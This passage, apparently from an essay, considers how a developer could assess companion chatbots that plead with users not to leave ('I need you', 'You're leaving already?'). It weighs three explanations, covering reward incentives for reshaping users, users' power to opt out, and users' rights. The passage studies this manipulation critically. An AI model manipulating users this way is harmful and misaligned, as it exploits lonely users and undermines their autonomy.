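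Under the attitude explanation, the developer has to examine her company as well as its chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the manipulative replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from some side effect, and whether designers know how common they are. The developer could find out what the company rewarded and who read the results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* recommends diagrams that trace how a system's actions affect its users and, through them, its later rewards. A system that earns rewards over a long period may have an incentive to change a user today so that she is easier to please tomorrow. The diagrams can reveal this incentive before anyone acts on it.

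If the worry is power, the content of the replies matters less than what users can do about them. The developer could check whether users can switch off the pleas, take their conversation history to another app, or complain to somebody who has to respond. She would also want to know how many users have nobody else to talk to. A companion might do badly on these measures even if it never pleads, and fairly well if it pleads clumsily with people who have plenty of friends.

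On Gibert's view, she would first need a list of users' other rights, such as rights not to be lied to and not to have their private data used without permission. She could then count false statements, probably including "I need you", and check what each user had agreed to. "You're leaving already?" is harder to classify because it is a question, and she would have to decide whether users have a right not to be asked it.
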